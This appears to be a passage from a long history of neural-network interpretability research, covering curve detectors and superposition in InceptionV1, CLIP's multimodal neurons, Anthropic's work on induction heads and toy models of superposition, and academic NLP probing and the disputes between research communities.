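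"Curve Detectors" argued that a strong activation should count for more than a weak one because it has more effect on the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for each of 90 images and 200 for each of ten others. Those ten are a tenth of the images but produce 2,000 of the neuron's total output of 2,900, or 69%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

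The team attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images. Many of the images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated seemed to contain faint curves when the team visualised which earlier neurons had influenced the activation. After hours of looking at curves, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer judge faint curves. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on feature visualization again, and Cammarata, the only person labelling the images, was a member of the team.

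Drawn curves avoided the problem of labelling photographs. They produced activations in the curve-detecting neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and the curves' colour and brightness made little difference. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector became less active and the next in the family became more active. Angles produced weaker activations than curves, and rounding off the corners made the activations stronger. Barely visible changes to a curve could also alter the activation by several standard deviations.

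The weights provide separate evidence. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each of the ten later detectors. If an earlier and a later detector respond to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve in that orientation, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later neuron therefore adds up signs of a curve at several points along its length. If the two respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The grids for the other later detectors show the same pattern, rotated, so understanding one detector largely means understanding all ten.

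This account is somewhat simplified. The real network has a narrow intermediate step between the two layers with its own max(0, ·), which Olah and colleagues left out when they calculated the grids. They also found many small weights whose purpose they did not know.

To check their understanding, the team wrote a replacement by hand, using a short Python program to set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program followed the algorithm they believed the network used, without copying the network's weights. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals, but handled colour and texture less well. Olah later called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems" in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going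 on inside neural networks*. The experiment shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but it can't show that the original neurons do nothing else, because the comparison used drawn curves.

Curve detectors were easy to predict, but the team also found neurons that nobody had thought to look for, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. They puzzled the researchers until they realised that this pattern appears where a sharp object is in front of a blurred background, so the detectors help to find the edges of objects.

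Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. By mid-2020, according to Olah, the team believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The amount of evidence varied enormously, since a few neurons had whole articles devoted to them while others had received only a few minutes' attention.

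### Dogs' heads and cars

The dog-head circuit shows how a network can recognise an object from different angles. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate sets of neurons for dogs' heads facing left and right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something more elaborate than a check for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Their explanation predicted this error, so the result is good evidence that the network uses the circuit.

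The car detector described earlier seems to respond only to cars, but Olah and colleagues found no dedicated car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron connected strongly to several neurons that mainly detected parts of dogs. They concluded that the network had first separated out the car feature and then spread it over neurons that already had another use. They called this superposition.

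Suppose, to take an invented example, that one neuron outputs 1 for a Labrador, another outputs 1 for a poodle, and both output 1 for a car. If their outputs are n₁ and n₂, a later neuron can recover each animal or object as follows:

| What the image shows | n₁ | n₂ | Labrador: max(0, n₁ − n₂) | Poodle: max(0, n₂ − n₁) | Car: max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
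| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Labrador and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons can represent three features, two for dogs and one for cars, as long as the two dog features rarely appear together. When they do, later neurons respond as if there were a car. Olah and colleagues likewise suggested that mixing dogs with cars does little harm because the two seldom appear in the same picture. A layer with many neurons could represent far more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

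If this interpretation is right, polysemantic neurons are a way of saving space, and inspecting neurons one at a time will miss features that are spread over many of them. The evidence in 2020 came from the weights of a single network, InceptionV1, which researchers interpreted using their own labels for the neurons. Researchers reexamined the network in 2026.

### The evidence for universality

Universality had the least support of the three claims, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A few such features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places. This goes further than Sejnowski and Rosenberg's result with NETtalk, where no unit in one network matched a unit in another. But the evidence covers only simple features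 that are useful for almost any image task, and Olah and colleagues did not know whether these were typical.

They also pointed out that correlated neurons are weak evidence of universality. Detectors for dog fur and for dogs' bodies, for example, will usually be active on the same photographs. A proper test would establish that the features are the same, then compare the weights that connect them over several layers. Without universality, they thought, circuits research would still be possible, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever those changed.

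### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In March 2021 the OpenAI group published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of CLIP, a newer model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. The group used feature visualization and collections of strongly activating photographs, as in the work on InceptionV1, but found much more abstract neurons. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They compared it with a neuron that neuroscientists found in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

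OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, described a way to exploit these neurons. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to the characters "$$$", and the researchers made CLIP classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding those characters to the image. CLIP could also classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on it. Studying the inside of the model had helped the researchers predict its mistakes.

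OpenAI researchers also found that CLIP had learned unintended associations. A neuron for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that interpretability tools might help developers find such problems before releasing a model.

It is harder to say what these neurons imply for the claim about features. A neuron that responds to a spider, the word "spider" and a man in a Spider-Man costume looks polysemantic until someone notices that all three relate to Spider-Man, and researchers have no agreed rule for how closely related the inputs must be to count as one feature. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* gives the example of a Barack Obama neuron that also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. Some information also had no neuron of its own. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco,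 sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor any obvious combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stored the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

### The end of *Distill*

The thread's last articles, in April 2021, covered larger patterns in networks, such as how neurons form groups when a layer is split into separate branches. Three months later *Distill* stopped accepting new work. Its editors explained in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that the volunteers who ran the journal were burnt out. They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article, and then had to decide whether to accept work they had helped to write. Critics also complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors.

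The editors no longer believed that a journal would help work in unusual formats gain recognition. Institutions open to such formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while more conservative ones ignored *Distill* too. The editors now recommended that authors publish most work of this kind on their own websites. Olah, who helped write the announcement, had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic, where a new team was starting to look for circuits in language models.

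## Anthropic takes apart the transformer, 2021 to 2022

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, but the Clarity team did not move there as a group. Only Olah co-wrote both *Zoom In* and Anthropic's first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Most of his 24 co-authors on the later paper had worked on language models or engineering, and several were founders of Anthropic.

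The research subject changed along with the people, from image networks to language models. Language models were coming into wide use, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that users and developers were still discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, years after the models were trained. The group published on its own website, as the editors of *Distill* had just advised others to do. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* took its name and approach from the earlier series on image networks. It opened in December 2021 with the framework paper, a set of exercises, some rough video talks and two software tools.

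### Splitting an attention head in two

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of no more than two layers and removed the MLPs, leaving models simple enough to analyze with algebra.

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if an early layer writes through a matrix W_out and a later one reads through W_in, the product W_in·W_out gives the strength of the connection between them, however many layers lie in between. The same method expresses the whole model as a sum of separate paths from input token to output score. The shortest path skips every layer and can use only the current token to predict the next one, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

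The other paths run through attention heads. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, a head first calculates a score for each pair of positions and then adds up what it reads:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here A is the table of attention. The model computes it with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the attention from each position adds up to 1. The four W matrices are learned, but they act only in pairs. The product W_QᵀW_K, which the paper calls the QK (query-key) circuit, sets where the head attends. The product W_O W_V, the OV (output-value) circuit, sets what the head copies from there and how that changes the prediction.

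In a model with one attention layer, each head therefore stores patterns of three tokens. If "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", the QK circuit makes "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the score of "mind" as the next token. Because the two circuits work separately, they also produce errors that can be predicted from the weights. If one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its OV circuit raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

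The researchers were careful not to overstate their understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of a single head becomes a table of 2.5 billion numbers. No part of the algorithm is mysterious, but the table is too large for anyone to hold in mind. They compared this to looking at a large database.

### The induction head

Ten of the twelve attention heads in Anthropic's one-layer model mostly copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens were plausible. The two-layer model used a better method, which was to predict B after the sequence A B … A, whatever tokens A and B were. The head that does this is called an induction head, and it depends on another head in the layer below.

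Take the sequence A B C A. In the first layer, a "previous token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at position 2 now contains both "this is B" and "the token before was A". In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 compares its own token, A, with the "token before" information at every position. With invented scores, the comparison looks like this:

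| Position | Token | What the first-layer head added | Score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | 0 | 0.7% |

The head attends almost entirely to position 2, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the score of B.

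A standard transformer needs more than one layer for this. With only one, the vector at position 2 would show only that the token is B, not which token came before it. A head could match the A at position 4 with the A at position 1, but it would then copy A. Putting both heads in the same layer would not help, because heads in a layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output.

To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about ordinary English could not help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the account. The QK circuits of these heads tended to match a token with itself, and their OV circuits tended to raise the score of whatever token they read.

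A model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Anthropic's researchers saw signs of a second method, in which the early head finds the previous A and copies its *position*, and the later head moves one place forward from there.

### From a small circuit to a large claim

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and by 2022 it was among the most discussed abilities of large models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

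A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. As a broad measure of how much a model gains from earlier text, the researchers compared its average loss on the 500th token of a text with that on the 50th. A larger drop means the model gained more from the text in between. Because they could not analyse the weights of models with MLPs, they defined induction heads by behaviour alone, as heads that attend to the right token in repeated random sequences and raise that token's score.

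The team examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. In every standard model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gain from context rose from under 0.15 nats of loss to about 0.4, which means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models developed no induction heads and showed no abrupt improvement.

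After the jump, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, where the name had already occurred. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

This coincidence in timing was the first of six arguments. For the second, the team altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of the previous position. A key is the vector that a head compares with the current token. The change gave heads information about the preceding token without a previous token head. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The third argument came from ablation. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost nearly all of their in-context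 learning.

The fourth argument concerned heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head but also did something more abstract. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word whose meaning should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The fifth argument was that the known mechanism should produce in-context learning and could extend from matching tokens to matching meanings. The last was that the measurements looked alike from the smallest models to the largest, with no sign of a different mechanism taking over.

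Olsson and colleagues graded each argument as support for the strong claim that induction heads perform *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same timing | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
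| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | no data |
| Abstract examples | none | none | plausibility |
| Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Continuity with size | none | none | analogy |

The evidence was weakest for the large models, which were the ones people cared about. The team had no ablations for them and only about 15 snapshots of each across training, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising. The team also took seriously a rival explanation, that the jump may mark the moment when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several products of that change, and a large model has room for many more such combinations than a small one.

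The measure is another reason for doubt, because after the jump the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion parameters, although large models are far better at learning a task from a few examples. Their advantage in loss arose mostly within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts counting. The 0.4 nats therefore don't capture the difference that made in-context learning famous. Researchers have since re-examined the claim and studied how the heads form. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) examined, among other things, why a model has more than one.

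### The problem of the MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with those layers, so the attention-only methods could explain well under a third of a real model. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness. They had found few neurons in language models that responded to one recognisable thing, which hindered the obvious next step of interpreting MLP neurons one by one, as the Clarity team had done with InceptionV1.

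Anthropic first tried to build a model with better neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that each MLP neuron applies to its sum. With the usual function, GeLU, a neuron's output depends only on its own sum. With the new one, SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one has a sum of 4 and the rest have 0, softmax gives the first neuron a share of 95%, and its output is 3.8. If all four have a sum of 1, each gets a share of 25% and outputs 0.25. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost intact, while one spread evenly over four loses three-quarters of its strength. This difference pushes training toward giving features their own neurons.

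In randomised blind tests, people judged substantially more of the SoLU neurons to be understandable, and the change reduced the model's performance little or not at all. These were quick judgements about what a neuron seemed to respond to, a much lower standard than the months of work on curve detectors. A discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, included a warning that the field had already produced many methods, such as saliency maps, that convinced their inventors but later worked less well than they had thought.

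The experiments also produced some evidence for superposition, which limits this approach. If a layer has more features than neurons, no activation function can give every feature its own neuron.

### Five features in two dimensions

Until then, superposition had been a guess that fitted the odd behaviour of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that a neural network really can do it, and to find out when. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they invented some. Each input x was a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature was absent, with the value 0, in a fixed share of the inputs, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

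h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function max(0, ·). Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training penalised the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how rare they were. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

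A worked version shows how the pentagon can succeed. Place the five directions 72° apart and give each a length of 1.2. Multiplying a direction by itself, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1.45. The same calculation gives 0.45 for two neighbours and −1.17 for two directions that are not neighbours. Set every constant in b to −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five sums before the constant are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Adding −0.45 brings the first down to 1 and the neighbours to 0, and ReLU turns the two negative numbers into 0. The network has restored the input exactly. It does less well with two features at once:

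| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the network misses both features that are present and reports one that isn't. Whether the arrangement pays depends on how often this happens. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in only 8% of inputs. If each is absent half the time, the figure is 81%. (The constant of −0.45 also makes weak features come out too weak, so a trained network has to compromise on its size.)

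Without the ReLU, the −1.17s would count as errors even when only one feature is present, and the network could do no better than store two features and discard the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

To measure how tightly a network packs its features, Elhage and colleagues divided the squared length of a feature's direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all feature directions, including its own. Five features arranged in a regular pentagon each get 2/5 of a dimension. In larger models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that matched regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Features that never occurred together tended to be opposite each other, which fits the earlier suggestion that InceptionV1 could safely mix car and dog features.

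Another experiment tested whether a network could also compute with features stored this way. The task was to output the absolute value of each input, which normally takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At that rate, a network with 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 features. When the features were rare enough, the network learned a useful approximation for more features than it had neurons, and nearly every neuron became polysemantic.

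Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently repeated the basic experiments, and their comments were published with the paper. There is little doubt about what the toy networks do, but it is much less certain how far the results apply to real networks, because the experimenters built the important conditions into the setup: more features than dimensions, each feature rare, and a reward for restoring every one. The paper offers some indirect support for real networks. For example, polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. It also describes the geometric shapes as possibly "too elegant to be true" outside the toy setting. Researchers were still testing superposition in real networks in 2026.

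### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features so that they could argue that the model contains no dangerous circuit. They proposed three ways to get such a list despite superposition.

The first approach was to train models that have no superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the total activation of the hidden layer easily removed it. In a real model, removing it could badly hurt performance, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one. The researchers saw some hope in designs that run only a small part of the network on each input, which could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

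The second approach was to leave the model unchanged and work out afterwards which directions its features occupy. This would avoid any loss of performance, but nobody would know in advance how many features to look for, and the search would take an enormous amount of computation. For a large language model, the researchers imagined a table of activations with millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other, from which a program might have to extract a thousand times as many features as neurons. The third approach combined the first two. Developers would change the model enough to reduce superposition, or to make the directions easier to find, and then search for them.

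In September 2022, all three looked very difficult to apply to a serious model. SoLU had been an attempt at the first. Over the next two years, Anthropic put most of its interpretability effort into the second, using sparse autoencoders to find the directions.

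## Academic language-model analysis and its quarrel with the newcomers, 2015 to 2024

When Anthropic's team turned to language models in 2021, university researchers had been examining the insides of such models for about six years. Most worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They wanted to know how much grammar and meaning a network learns when it is trained only to predict text.

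### Cells that track quotations and sentiment

Before the transformer, many of the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network like Elman's, with memory cells added. Learned gates control when each cell stores a new value, keeps the old one or passes it on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the activation of one cell at a time. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line ended, and a third rose with the indentation of the code.

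Training passed error signals back over only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had developed on shorter passages and then generalised to longer ones. They found the cell by manual inspection, which shows that such cells exist but not how typical they are.

For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a larger LSTM at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labelling which ones were favourable. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier that used all the units reached 92.88%. The researchers also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text, a technique now called steering. The model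 wrote praise at 1 and complaints at −1, though some of the complaints contained favourable sentences.

### Probes that learned the task themselves

Most properties have no such unit, so NLP researchers relied on probes, which can use the whole activation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties, and often took high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned the property.

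*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how probing could give misleading results. For example, a probe might be trained to label each word's part of speech from the model's activations. Even if the activation at "walk" encoded only which word it was, a flexible probe could score well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. The probe, rather than the model, would then have learned the grammar.

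Their control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher draws one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random for each word in the vocabulary. If "walk" draws "adverb", then "adverb" is the correct answer for "walk" in every sentence. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

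| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer.

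Other researchers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that it removes ambiguity, since "walk" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one random label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends partly on the model, although it was meant to isolate the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. Researchers still used control tasks afterwards, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

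### BERT and the dispute over attention

In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. So many researchers studied it that the work became known as BERTology. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found attention heads that matched grammatical relations with high accuracy. Some linked verbs with their direct objects, and others linked nouns with their determiners or connected two mentions of the same person or thing. Many other heads attended to separator tokens or to a fixed relative position. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, reported that no single head contained the complete syntactic tree of a sentence.

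In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the appealing idea that highlighting the words that receive the most attention explains a model's output. They used LSTMs with an added attention layer. In one negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but they found another set of attention weights that concentrated on "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

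An invented example shows how this can happen. The attention layer adds up the hidden states at all the words, weighted by attention. An LSTM's state at one word already contains information about its neighbours, so the states at "waste" and "was" might each contribute −4 to the score before weighting. The total is then −4 whether "waste" gets 90% of the attention and "was" gets 10%, or the reverse. This overlap between states would also explain why attention agreed better with other measures of importance in simpler networks that processed each word separately. For film reviews, the average agreement was about 0.65 in those networks and 0.37 in the LSTMs, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking of the words.

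Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention scores from the network that computes them. Scores set by hand for one review may form a pattern that the trained network would never produce. The two sides also disagreed about whether an explanation has to be faithful to count as one. The experiments used LSTMs, so they did not settle the question for transformers. But a transformer's attention weights reflect only what Elhage and colleagues later called the QK circuit, not what the head copies.

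### Causal interventions by 2020

Selective probes and attention maps do not show whether a model uses the information it contains, and neither did Elman's plots. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) addressed this question for an LSTM in *Under the Hood*. Their probes suggested that when the model chose the wrong verb, it had often encoded the subject's number badly from the start. They paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its activations slightly to move the probe's answer towards the correct one, and let it continue. The share of sentences in which the model preferred the right verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This is good evidence that the model used the information the probe had found, though the method was not a practical way to fix the model's grammar because the researchers had to supply the correct answer.

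Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics. A drug may affect a disease directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or attention head like the aspirin, as an intermediate step between the prompt and the prediction. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had for "man", then recalculated the ratio, a technique known as activation patching.

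They applied the same idea to attention, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Changing the attention of ten heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. The effect was less concentrated than this suggests, because many of the remaining heads worked in the opposite direction and reduced the total, so fewer heads with strong effects were needed to match it.

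Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested a hypothesis about an entire algorithm by swapping BERT's internal vectors between examples. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers". A simple program could work out which of the two words is more general, then reverse the result if the sentences contain "not". If BERT stored the result of the first step in a particular vector, replacing that vector with one from an example where the words had the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, while using one from an example with the same relation should not change it.

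Geiger and colleagues tried about seven million swaps at the most promising location, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. The predictions held for every pair within a group of 98 examples, and within three smaller groups. Chance would almost never produce a group of even 20. But the largest group was under 4% of the examples, and the researchers had used an automated search to find groups that fit. They concluded that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm, and noted that BERT might store the same information in different places for different inputs.

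### The newcomers and the complaints of 2023

By then the academic field had its own institutions. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

The people who took up Anthropic's approach mostly came from outside academic language-model analysis. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, arguments that language models threaten human survival had drawn many of them to the subject. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and some opposed publication altogether, fearing it would help others build dangerous systems. The newcomers may have mistaken the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, but many academics did not know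 about the discussions.

As the newcomers' work reached academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that it ignored theirs. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper on controlling language models "fails to engage with a large body of work". Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that earlier papers had made many of the claims in one post, and suspected that its autoencoder was unnecessary for many of the findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected these remarks, come from the academic side, and a handful of posts is too few to establish how common the frustration was.

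The academics contributed to the divide through the ACL's restrictions on preprints, since relaxed, which discouraged people who were used to sharing results immediately. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023 to discuss the divide. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's first transformer papers, conceded there that the newcomers had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues.

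Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, they also write that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. But Saphra and Wiegreffe describe concern about catastrophic risk as characteristic of the newcomers, and say the two communities shared curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools.

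### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which had such a bad reputation that a senior colleague at Google had dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". The distinction was useful in computer vision, but NLP researchers had never relied mainly on saliency maps and already studied neurons, attention heads and causal effects. Once the newcomers began studying language models, the name no longer marked a clear difference in method.

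Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use the word. Applied to work described so far, they give different answers:

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | A saliency map | Clark and colleagues on BERT's heads | Vig and colleagues on gender | Olsson and colleagues on induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | no | no | yes | yes |
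| Broad technical: describes anything inside the model | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the newcomers' community | no | no | no | yes |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some researchers want a stricter technical meaning, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. The explanation of induction heads would then also fail to qualify, because it covers only part of that path. In his popular 2022 guide, Nanda instead wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, relies on activation patching.

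The academics adopted the label anyway, and Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Using the label also let academics join a conversation that was attracting attention. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on observation and individual remarks, not a survey. Adoption was also uneven. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one large database for publications from 2024 and found only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Their search missed most blog posts and any paper that used other words. In 2026 Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, wrote that the scattered communities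 had increasingly converged under the term.

### What was reinvented and what was new

The complaint that newcomers reinvented existing methods is strongest for activation patching. Nanda's guide credited the technique to the 2022 ROME paper, but Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had each published it in 2020 and clearly explained why probes were not enough.

The criticism that the newcomers repeated earlier academic work is weaker for induction heads. Researchers had already catalogued what individual heads in BERT attend to, but Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that Anthropic's account of how two heads work together went further and excited NLP researchers too. Academics had also studied how language models change during training, but the newcomers made it one of their main interests.

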